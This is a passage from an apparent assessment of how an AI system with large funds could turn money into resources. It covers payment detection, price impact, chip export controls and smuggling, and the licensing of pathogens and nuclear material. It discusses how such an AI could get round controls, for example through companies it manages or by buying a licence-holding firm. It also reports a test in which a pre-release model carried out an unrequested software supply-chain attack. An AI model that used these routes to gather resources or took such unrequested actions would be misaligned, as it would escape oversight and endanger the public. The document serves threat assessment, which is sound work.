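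| Chance per payment | 10 payments | 100 payments | 1,000 payments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

These chances are invented. The UN's 0.2 per cent does not belong in the first column, because it is a share of money seized, whereas *p* is the chance that somebody notices a single payment. Nobody has published a reliable value of *p* for payments made by AI systems, and *p* would differ greatly between a 30-cent purchase of data and a deposit on a warehouse.

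Real payments are seldom independent. If all 100 go through the same bank to the same supplier, the bank's software may treat them alike. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that it flags all of them and a 99 per cent chance that it flags none. The chance that any payment is flagged is then still 1 per cent after 100 payments, far lower than the formula gives. Later payments may even be less likely to be flagged, because a payment that looked odd in January may look normal for that customer by June.

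The error can also go the other way, because each payment adds to what investigators can see. A later payment that spends from two seemingly unrelated addresses may reveal that they have the same owner. If the chance of detection starts at 1 per cent and rises by 0.02 of a percentage point with each payment, it reaches about 3 per cent by the hundredth, but the chance that at least one of the hundred is detected is 87 per cent. A single discovery can expose earlier payments too, since the ledger still shows them and the suppliers probably kept their invoices.

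Detecting a transfer does not guarantee that anyone can stop it, as Bybit found. If the AI has already bought and used a month of computing, a freeze can't undo the work. The AI can still lose the money left in the account and any goods that someone can repossess, and the person named in the records also bears some of the loss. Detection is therefore a greater obstacle to an AI that needs many payments over a year than to one that can get what it wants with its first few.

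## How large purchases move prices

An AI system may get less for its money or other assets than current prices suggest, even if nobody notices or freezes its payments, because a large trade moves the price. On some blockchain markets, a formula sets every price, so one can calculate exactly how much a large seller loses.

### Selling into a pool

A *constant-product pool* is a smart contract that holds two assets and lets anyone swap one for the other. If it holds x tokens and y dollars, each trade must leave x × y unchanged, ignoring fees. The price for a very small trade is y/x, which is $1 a token in a pool with 10 million tokens and $10 million.

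Someone then sells the pool 5 million tokens, nominally worth $5 million. The pool now has 15 million tokens, so the dollars left in it must satisfy, in millions,

15 × y = 10 × 10

That makes y about 6.67, and the seller receives the other $3.33 million. The average price is 67 cents a token, and the price for the next small trade has fallen to 44 cents. In general, selling q tokens yields

y × q / (x + q)

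This is always less than y, however many tokens the seller has. An AI with 10 million of these tokens would seem to have $10 million, but it would get only $5 million by selling them all here.

Uniswap charges traders 0.3 per cent of what they put in, according to *An Empirical Study of Market Inefficiencies in Uniswap and SushiSwap* (2022). The seller of 5 million tokens would lose less than $7,000 to this fee, compared with $1.67 million to price impact. Market depth matters far more than the fee. If the pool held twice as much of both assets, the sale would raise $4 million.

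Large purchases raise prices, just as large sales lower them. In an example from *Strategic Analysis of Just-In-Time Liquidity Provision in Concentrated Liquidity Market Makers* (2025), a pool holds 100 ether and 10,000 of a dollar stablecoin, so ether starts at $100. Buying 10 ether costs about $1,111, 11 per cent more than at the starting price. Buying half the ether would cost an average of $200 per coin, and no amount of money would buy all of it.

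Selling in several parts doesn't help by itself, because the price stays where the last trade left it. *An analysis of Uniswap markets* (2019) proves that splitting a trade costs slightly more once fees are included. Splitting the sale helps only if other traders buy tokens from the pool between the parts. If the token sells for $1 elsewhere, they will buy until the pool's price is back at $1, and two sales of 2.5 million tokens would then raise $2 million each. But there are few such buyers for a token that trades mainly in one pool, as some tokens in DAO treasuries may.

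### What a trade reveals

On a stock exchange, traders have to guess why somebody else is buying or selling. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, built the standard model of how this affects prices. It has an insider who knows what a share is worth, noise traders who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and market makers who take the other side of every trade. The market makers see only the total order, so they can't tell how much of it came from the insider. A large buy order makes it more likely that the insider has good news, so they raise the price in proportion:

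price change = λ × net number of shares bought

In the simplest version, with one round of trading, λ equals s/(2u). The standard deviation s measures how uncertain outsiders are about the share's value, and the standard deviation u measures how much the noise traders' total order varies. If s is $4 and u is 10,000 shares, λ is $0.0002 per share, so net purchases of 10,000 shares raise the price by $2. An insider who knows that the share is worth $4 more than its price makes the most money by buying 10,000 shares, which on average moves the price halfway to the share's true value. A larger order would raise the price enough to reduce the insider's total profit. Kyle (2023) explains that more noise trading makes a market deeper, while more private information makes it shallower.

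An AI that sells shares to pay for servers may know nothing special about the company, but market makers would still lower the price because they can't see why it is selling. They would probably lower it further if they knew that the seller was an AI with a record of good forecasts. The effect can be large in small, thinly traded shares (Duke University lecture slides, 2025). Something similar happens outside financial markets when a landowner learns that one buyer has bought all the neighbouring plots and asks for a higher price.

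### The square-root law

Kyle's λ makes price impact proportional to the size of the order, which works for small orders. For large ones, researchers have found that impact grows more slowly, following the *square-root law*:

impact ≈ Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Impact is the average change in price between the start and end of the order, as a fraction of the price. Q is the number of shares in the order, and V is the total number traded in a day. σ is the share's daily volatility, the typical size of its daily price move, and Y is a constant that is usually near 1. If Y is 1, volatility is 2 per cent and the order is 10 per cent of daily volume, the price moves by Yσ√(Q/V) = 1 × 2% × √0.1, or about 0.6 per cent. An order four times as large would move the price only twice as far.

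A buyer gets the early shares for less than the final price. If the price follows the same curve while the order is under way, the average extra cost is two-thirds of the final move, or about 0.4 per cent, which is about $42,000 on a $10 million order. The total extra cost still grows faster than the order, so doubling the order multiplies that cost by about 2.8.

Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the law on eight years of records from the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Traders usually split a large order into small ones, and most public data don't show which small orders belong together. The Tokyo records identify the server that sent each order, which let the researchers follow individual accounts. They estimated the exponent, which is 0.5 for a square root, in 2,299 cases, counting a stock twice if it was heavily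 traded both before and after the exchange updated its system in 2015. The average was 0.489. Their method also gave 0.489 for a simulated market that obeyed the law exactly, so the small gap probably comes from the method.

Earlier studies, many based on a single firm's trades, had found exponents between 0.4 and 0.7 in shares, futures, options and bitcoin. The Tokyo result suggests that the square root is more than a rough average of different curves. The constant, Y, is less settled. Sato and Kanazawa put it at about 0.84 on average, but they measure volatility as the gap between a day's highest and lowest prices. That gap is usually wider than the typical daily move, so using the typical move for σ should give a somewhat larger Y.

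The study covers only heavily traded shares, treats purchases on different days as separate orders, and excludes days when the exchange's emergency price limits took effect. Its results therefore can't show what would happen to prices if one buyer took a tenth of daily volume every day for a year.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which also uses Tokyo data, argues that impact is mechanical. It finds that the small orders that make up a large one each follow the square-root law, and that the effect of each fades with time. If this is right, a purchase moves the price even when it reveals no information, and an AI could not avoid the cost by convincing other traders that it had no secret information.

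### When supply can't keep up

Servers, generators and chips come from factories, which can't raise output much at short notice. The *elasticity of supply* is the percentage by which sellers increase output when the price rises by 1 per cent, and the *elasticity of demand* is the percentage by which buyers cut back. If buyers want D per cent more at the old price, the price rises by roughly

D / (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)

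Suppose demand rises by 5 per cent, supply elasticity is 0.1 and demand elasticity is 0.4. The price rises by 5/(0.1 + 0.4), or 10 per cent. At that price, makers produce 1 per cent more and buyers cut back by 4 per cent, which together cover the extra 5 per cent. If a new buyer caused the increase, most of its goods would be ones that other customers would have bought, and only a fifth would come from new production. If makers had time to build factories and supply elasticity rose to 1, the price would rise by only 3.6 per cent. The formula works only for fairly small changes.

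### Memory chips in 2026

Prices have changed far more in the market for DRAM, the working memory in computers. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) cites the research firm TrendForce, which found that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 45 to 50 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 and expected another 55 to 60 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. The two rises together would more than double the price in six months. Makers were moving production to memory for AI servers, and American cloud companies had brought their orders forward. Some PC makers had to pay more for memory from middlemen.

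Worldwide DRAM revenue was nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369 per cent in a year, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Shipments had grown by only about 4 per cent, so the average price had risen to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier, although a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory explains part of that. Taken at face value, these figures imply a supply elasticity of about 0.03, calculated with logarithms because the changes are so large.

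An AI that spent $10 million on memory would account for 0.005 per cent of a quarter's sales. Its purchase would have no visible effect on the price, but the AI would pay a price that other buyers had already pushed up. If a thousand AI systems each spent $10 million in the same quarter, they would add about 5 per cent to demand. With the elasticities of 0.1 and 0.4, that would raise the price by 10 per cent.

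The largest buyers are getting much less for each extra dollar. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) predicts that the big cloud companies' capital spending will grow by half in 2027, and that the share spent on DRAM and NAND flash, two kinds of memory chip, will rise from 47 to 68 per cent. For every $100 the companies spent in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027, but the amount left for everything except memory would fall from $53 to $48. The cost of memory also affects the price of renting AI chips.

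Memory prices are now rising more slowly. TrendForce expected DRAM prices to rise by 10 to 15 per cent and NAND flash prices by 15 to 20 per cent in the last quarter of 2026 (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026). Its DRAM forecasts for 2027 add up to a rise of 8 to 31 per cent over the year (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026).

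Memory may be getting harder to buy. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two or three quarters. Long-term contracts may partly explain why prices aren't rising faster. Such contracts limit the price of almost half the memory customers buy, according to Megaobzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти*, a Russian summary of TrendForce's data. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*, adds that these limits have kept some sellers' price increases below the market average. A new buyer without a contract can't count on paying the average price, or on getting the chips at all.

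### The Hunt brothers' silver

Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, sons of a Texas oilman, bought enough silver in 1979 to change the market. They had started buying in the early 1970s, when silver cost about $2 an ounce. They wanted protection against inflation, according to Portland State University's *The Hunt Family Silver Venture*, a timeline drawn from a book about the later trial. By 1974 they had about 50 million ounces. The price passed $6, then fell when Mexico sold 55 million ounces.

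The most detailed account of what followed is *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 1979 the brothers set up a company with two Saudi partners and began buying much faster. By 1 January 1980 they and the company controlled about 195 million ounces of silver, about 15 per cent of the world's estimated stocks. Five months earlier they had controlled 123 million.

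About half of the Hunts' silver was in *futures contracts*, which commit the buyer to take silver at a set price on a later date. The buyer puts down only a deposit, or *margin*, at first. In late 1979, a buyer could control more than $170,000 of silver with a $30,000 deposit. The exchanges settle gains and losses in cash every day, so each $1 rise in the price per ounce brought the Hunts and their company about $97 million.

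Silver rose from about $9 an ounce in July 1979 to more than $50 on 17 January 1980. At that price, the position had an "apparent value" of more than $9.8 billion. The SEC staff called the value "apparent" because it assumed that someone could sell that much silver at or near the quoted price.

Financial Advisor's *Hunt's Death Revives Memory of Billions Lost on Silver Wager* describes grandmothers selling the family cutlery and thieves melting down jewellery in response to high silver prices. High prices also quickly reduced industrial demand. The average daily swing in the silver price grew from about 1.2 per cent in August to 9 per cent in January, and trading volume dropped substantially. If we use the daily swing as σ, the square-root law implies that an order for a tenth of daily volume would have moved the price by about 0.4 per cent in August and 2.8 per cent in January. The law treats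 volatility (σ) and daily volume (V) as given, but a buyer this large can change both.

By October 1979, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) were worried about the Hunts' share of the silver, according to ThinkAdvisor's *The Silver Crisis* (2009). The two main American silver exchanges, Comex in New York and the Chicago Board of Trade, then changed their rules several times.

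| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 25 October 1979 | Comex raised the margin on silver contracts |
| 7 January 1980 | Comex limited traders to 500 contracts for delivery in any month |
| 21 January | Comex stopped all silver futures trades except those that closed existing positions or hedged a business risk |
| 22 January | Chicago imposed a similar rule, and ordered traders to cut their February positions by a quarter each week |
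| 23 January | Comex told brokers to count several of the family's accounts, and the company's, as one when applying its limits |
| 4 February | Comex's margin on positions as large as the Hunts' doubled to $60,000 a contract at some firms |

After 21 January, a holder of Comex silver futures could sell them only to hedgers or to people closing out bets on a lower price. The next day silver fell by about $10, to $34 an ounce. The Hunts now had to pay cash in the daily settlements. They had also just agreed to buy 28.5 million ounces from a subsidiary of Engelhard, a metals company, for about $1.04 billion, with $434 million due on 31 March.

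The Hunts' silver-related loans rose from $522 million to $1.4 billion in ten weeks, and several banks refused to lend more. Barclays rejected a request for $100 million in early March, partly because if the Hunts defaulted, selling the silver that secured the loan would lower the price so much that the proceeds might not repay it. The quoted value of the silver did not account for this drop.

On 25 and 26 March the Hunt brothers told their brokers that they could not pay. The price of silver fell to $10.80 on 27 March, and the brokers sold most of the family's remaining futures over two days. The brothers and their company owed about $1.75 billion, not counting margin, and the family refinanced its debts largely through a $1.1 billion bank loan to its oil company. In 1985 the CFTC accused the brothers of manipulating the market in a scheme that eventually cost them more than $1 billion,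 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80*. In 1988 a jury in a separate case found them liable for manipulation. Bunker Hunt settled with the CFTC the next year without admitting or denying its charges. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that taxes and court judgments were going to take most of his holdings.

The Hunts alleged that exchange governors had changed the rules out of self-interest, since some of them or their employers had bet on lower prices. A CFTC review found no proof of this. The new rules probably hastened the fall, but high prices were already bringing more silver to market and deterring industrial buyers. The final slide began five weeks after the last rule change in the table. Comex's decision to combine the family's accounts may be the most relevant measure for an AI, because an exchange that linked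 several companies to one AI could apply a single limit to them all.

### Buying slowly

Large traders usually respond to price impact by splitting an order into parts and spreading them over time. This gives new sellers time to appear and lets the effect of each part fade. According to *The "double" square-root law*, the effect fades with the inverse square root of time. If the impact of a small order were 0.6 per cent after one hour, it would be 0.3 per cent after four hours and 0.2 per cent after nine.

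The square-root law already describes orders that traders have split into smaller trades, so spreading an order over more time may save little. Total volume over four days is four times that of one day, which halves √(Q/V), but prices also typically move twice as far in four days as in one, which cancels the gain. Spreading out purchases saves the most for a trader who would otherwise have bought everything within minutes.

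Trading slowly is also risky, because the price can change in the meantime. Suppose an AI wants to sell $50 million of a share that trades $20 million a day. If it limits itself to a tenth of daily volume, it can sell $2 million a day and needs 25 trading days, or five weeks. With daily volatility of 2 per cent, the price will typically have moved by 2% × √25, or 10 per cent, by the end of the sale for reasons unrelated to it. The price is as likely to rise as to fall, but an AI that needs the money to pay a bill may not be able to take the risk.

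When prices are rising steadily, delaying a purchase is much more likely to increase its cost. If TrendForce's forecast for the last quarter of 2026 is right, a buyer who waited three months for DRAM would pay 10 to 15 per cent more. Splitting an order can also mean more payments for someone to notice.

### How much is too much

The size of trade at which price impact costs about 1 per cent depends heavily on the market.

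| Market | Trade that loses about 1% | Share of the market |
|---|---:|---|
| A pool of 10 million tokens and $10 million | $100,000 | 1% of the pool's tokens |
| A share with $100 million of daily trading and 2% volatility | $56 million | 56% of a day's volume |
| A physical good with $200 billion of quarterly sales and elasticities of 0.1 and 0.4 | $1 billion | 0.5% of a quarter's sales |

The figure for the share is the least certain, because few of the orders studied made up so much of a day's trading. Even so, an AI with $10,000 would rarely notice price impact unless it traded very obscure tokens. With $10 million, it would lose half its money in the pool but very little in the other two markets. With $10 billion, it would lose heavily in all three, and p(N) in the bookkeeping formula would rise well above the list price.

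The formulas also become less reliable for very large sums, because they assume that everyone else behaves as before. Other buyers may stock up when they expect a shortage, which raises the price further, and owners may hold out for a better offer. Eventually high prices attract new supply, which helps a buyer who can wait but may ruin one who has borrowed against goods bought at the peak.

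## Goods that money alone cannot buy

A buyer who offers more money for a rationed good may still get none of it, whereas a buyer who pushes up the price of silver still gets silver. Several of the purchases that would make a rich AI system most dangerous are of rationed goods, so an assessor has to know how well the rationing works against a buyer who can offer more money.

### Why societies ration some things on purpose

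The economist James Tobin observed in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (1970) that many people who tolerate unequal incomes still want certain things shared more evenly, such as food in wartime, military service and votes. Economists, by contrast, usually prefer giving poor people money to giving them particular goods. Tobin wrote that a graduate student could easily prove that selling a vote leaves both buyer and seller better off, yet democracies forbid it.

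The philosopher Michael Walzer called such bans *blocked exchanges* in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). His list includes human beings, political office, criminal justice and exemption from military service. In 1863 a man drafted into the Union army could pay $300 to stay at home, which caused so much resentment that Congress largely ended the practice a year later. Walzer worried that without such bans, people who are good at making money would end up with everything else too. He also expected people to get around them.

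Governments restrict dangerous materials for a different reason, to prevent harm to other people. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares taxing a harmful activity with capping it, when the government is unsure what either will cost. A cap tends to work better if the harm rises steeply with each extra unit. A tax on anthrax would stop poor buyers but not rich ones, and one rich buyer could do enormous damage.

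### Pathogens and nuclear material

In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program controls about 60 viruses, bacteria and toxins, including Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Before it can hold any of them, a laboratory must register, name a responsible official, describe the work, submit security and emergency plans, and admit inspectors. The FBI uses fingerprints to check everyone who would have access, and also checks whoever owns or controls a private laboratory. Fugitives and people under indictment for serious crimes can't qualify. Approvals last three years at most, and the programme must authorise each transfer between laboratories in advance. By international agreement, only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia, may keep smallpox virus.

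The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian use of plutonium and enriched uranium. An applicant must give the names, addresses and citizenship of its principal officers, and show that its staff are qualified and its equipment and procedures are safe. For the more dangerous quantities, the applicant also needs armed security and a system to account for the material. Under the Atomic Energy Act, only a "person" can hold a licence, a term that covers individuals, companies, institutions and governments, but not software.

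An AI system has no fingerprints, citizenship or criminal record for anyone to check, and a court can't imprison it. A company that an AI manages could apply in its own name to run a laboratory that handles anthrax, but it would still need a whole staff of vetted scientists and security officers. That is much harder than opening a bank account, which takes only one willing owner. The laboratory's staff would all know what it stores, and any of them could report something odd.

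### Where advanced chips may go

Advanced AI chips are sold freely in much of the world, and the United States mainly restricts who may receive them abroad. It has required licences for sales to China since 2022. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the controls to computing power that customers use remotely. A supplier now needs a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to certain companies (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

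The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a figure of 750. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American and the seller files monthly reports.

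For an AI system, the question about the ultimate parent is the important one. A company that an AI manages for an American owner can buy chips inside the United States without an export licence. A customer that can't identify its ultimate parent is in a worse position, at least in a foreign data centre. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the rule presumes that the chip supplier knows of a prohibited use.

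*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments go further and treat AI chips somewhat like uranium, tracking each one's location to keep them from terrorists and pariah states. A bill now before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location tracking for advanced chips. Treating chips like uranium makes sense as a goal, but the present controls fall short of it. Nvidia says that tens of millions of its processors are in service in approved countries, while the material for nuclear weapons is kept at a small number of guarded sites.

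### The H200s in Hong Kong

A buyer may need approval from two governments that disagree. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200, an older but still useful chip, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. An independent laboratory in the US had to test the chips, buyers had to screen their own customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. The chips also carried a 25 per cent tariff.

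By May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), though the department's records mark them "Approved, not shipped". Beijing, which wants companies to use Chinese chips, then withheld permission for large imports. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, while several big internet companies had each received around 10,000. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, but did not explain why.

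None of this was for lack of money. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the less powerful Nvidia cards that the export rules allow, at a combined list price above $35 billion.

### What smuggling costs the buyer

Banned chips still reach China, and their price there is an unusually direct measure of how much the ban obstructs buyers. The figures below are for a server with eight of Nvidia's top chips.

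| Date | Price in China | Multiple of the US price |
|---|---:|---:|
| July 2025 (B200 chips) | 3–3.5 million yuan | about 1.5 |
| Late 2025 (B300 chips) | 4 million yuan | about 1.2 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan | 1.8 |
| Mid-2026 | over 8 million yuan | 2 to 2.8 |
| Late November 2026 | 22 million yuan | 2.5 to 6 |

The July 2025 price comes from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* (2025), and the next two from The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026). The mid-2026 price comes from Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. The range for November is wide because the sources give different American prices. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), a blog post relaying the South China Morning Post, gives a US price of $770,000 to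 $1.2 million for a similar server. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, which draws on the Washington Post, gives $500,000 to $600,000. Both give a Chinese price of about $3 million or slightly more.

Prices rose as enforcement tightened. Reuters' sources blamed the spring jump on the prosecution of a co-founder of Supermicro, a server maker. The November rule reduced supply again. Delivery now takes several weeks or longer, and one dealer in Shenzhen has had no B300 servers for some time, even to rent. Nvidia refuses to service diverted machines. At American rates, $3 million would rent one of these servers continuously for about six years.

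With $30 million, a buyer could get about 30 servers in the US, at $1 million each, or ten in China. In the bookkeeping formula, the ban has tripled p(N) without reducing R to zero. A year earlier, the same ban had raised the price by only a fifth. However, these are dealers' quoted prices, which leave out buyers who paid and received nothing or whom the police caught. Large orders also attract attention. One $120 million order was big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff.

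### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI, a research group, based this on two estimates. For the sellers' side, it added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000, and adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases, giving a median of about 530,000. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by what each probably sells in a year, giving a median of about 700,000.

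The least certain number in the calculation is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for a range of 10 to 80 per cent. Customs records offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page describes a later finding that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

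Other estimates use different periods and units. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks restricted hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts that figure to between 1.5 million and 2.1 million chips. SemiAnalysis has not published its own chip count.

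In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, an Nvidia spokesperson calls chip diversion "a drop in the bucket" and puts it below half of one per cent "in recent court cases", which exclude any diversion that nobody has prosecuted. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December that some chips had ended up in China.

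The controls have still had a large effect. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips were about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's, which implies that China had roughly 9 per cent of the total. China has the world's second-largest economy and companies eager to spend, so it would probably have bought far more if it could. A smaller buyer can more easily get around such controls, because a dealer who can't find 10,000 servers may still find ten.

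### ASML's machines and places in the factory

A seller can also turn down money that the law would let it take. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips. It sold 44 of them in 2024, and the most advanced model costs about €350 million. Only a handful of chipmakers buy them, and they order years ahead. A new customer would need ASML to accept the order and the Dutch government to license the export. The government has never licensed one for China. The customer would also depend on ASML's engineers, who take months to install a machine and then keep it running. Another bill in Congress, the Match Act, would use that dependence by pressing allied countries to stop servicing chip-making tools in China.

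An AI system is more likely to want finished chips. Making them requires capacity at a few factories, most of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC, as well as advanced packaging and special memory, which are also scarce (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). Big customers reserve capacity long before they need it. Nvidia, for example, had about $50 billion in commitments to its suppliers in October 2025.

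Nvidia chooses which customers to supply when chips run short. In 2024, Oracle founder Larry Ellison told analysts, only partly joking, that he and Elon Musk, two of the richest people alive, had taken Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to dinner and begged him to take more of their money.

Nvidia could have auctioned its chips during the shortage, but a company that expects to sell chips for decades has reasons not to charge as much as it can. Regular customers would resent it, and relying on a few very rich customers would give them too much power over the company. Sellers also like to know that a buyer has a building and electricity ready and won't just resell the goods. An AI with cash but no record as a customer would have low priority, though it could often buy from a customer with higher priority.

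### Waiting for electricity in Texas

A large data centre can wait years for a grid connection. By August 2026, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had connection requests for an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. Much of the requested demand will never arrive, as the chair of the state's utility commission has said. A developer who isn't sure where to build has good reason to apply in several places.

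On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the whole queue and paused *Batch Zero*, ERCOT's plan to study a first group of large requests together. He warned that projects could lose access to the grid if they did not disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT hoped to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres (National Law Review, 2026, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*).

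*Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that the permit freeze ended sooner than planned. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, though ERCOT's reports were not due until 10 December. The first permit afterwards appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. The incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised her own pause after she takes office on 19 January.

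Money helps a developer in such a queue but can't buy an earlier place. Under a 2025 state law, applicants must prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and agree to lose power in an emergency. A rich developer can meet those terms easily, or leave the queue by building its own power plant, as Chevron is doing for a Microsoft data centre. The audit has also made the queue partly an identity check, because developers must disclose each project's "ownership structure", according to FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*.

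An AI with a moderate budget would never join this queue. The 2025 law applies to sites that draw at least 75 megawatts, which is enough to run and cool nearly 40,000 advanced chips at about 2 kilowatts each. A buyer with $10 million would have about 80 chips.

### The parts of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI does not sell

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version, which OpenAI began to release two days later, refuses advanced cyber requests, so a more expensive subscription doesn't give users those capabilities. The company plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

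Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest what OpenAI is holding back. In 29 per cent of simulated runs with the cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of Astra carried out an unrequested attack on the software supply chain, the code that other organisations install and trust.

OpenAI decides which customers to trust and can reverse that decision. It can end a customer's access within minutes, whereas a vial that a laboratory sends to the wrong person may never be recovered. Vetted access is therefore a stronger control than a single check at the point of sale, as long as OpenAI notices the misuse. It doesn't stop an AI system that can already do the same work itself, or that gets the ability from another developer with looser rules.

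### Testing "not for sale at any price"

Money alone can clearly buy advanced chips. That doesn't mean it can buy anthrax or plutonium, because smugglers of those have far fewer goods to divert and far fewer customers, and they risk much longer prison sentences.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has recorded more than 4,000 incidents since 1993 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside proper control. Fewer than 20 of the confirmed trafficking cases involved highly enriched uranium or plutonium, mostly in tiny amounts. Some rich buyers have tried to get nuclear weapons and failed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which by some estimates had about $1 billion in assets, looked into the price of a nuclear warhead in the early 1990s. Libya paid a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan around $100 million, by most estimates, for enrichment equipment and weapon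 designs, but it had no working enrichment plant when it gave up the programme in 2003.

The evidence on pathogens is thinner. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reviewed reports from American laboratories for 2004 to 2010 and confirmed one loss, during shipping, and no thefts. Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but the group had a harmless vaccine strain and nobody fell ill. The most serious known failure did not involve a sale. The FBI concluded that a government scientist with authorised access sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, although a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it.

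Successful secret purchases would not appear in these records, so nobody can be sure that money has never bought such materials. Still, the failures of Libya and Aum Shinrikyo are better evidence than an absence of reports, because both had money and tried hard. Aum did make the nerve agent sarin, which it used to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Libya and Aum also lacked expertise, which a capable AI might have. If it did, controls on the materials would matter even more than they did in the 1990s.

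### Buying the company that holds the licence

A buyer who cannot purchase a licence may be able to purchase the company that holds it, so regulators also control changes of ownership. The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's written consent for any direct or indirect transfer of control of a nuclear licence. The new owner of a private laboratory with dangerous pathogens must pass an FBI check. A foreign buyer of an American company with sensitive technology may face review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments that can recommend that the president block a deal. In 2018 President Trump blocked Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying the chip designer Qualcomm for about $117 billion. Buyers must also notify the competition authorities of large acquisitions of any kind, and usually wait at least 30 days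 before completing them.

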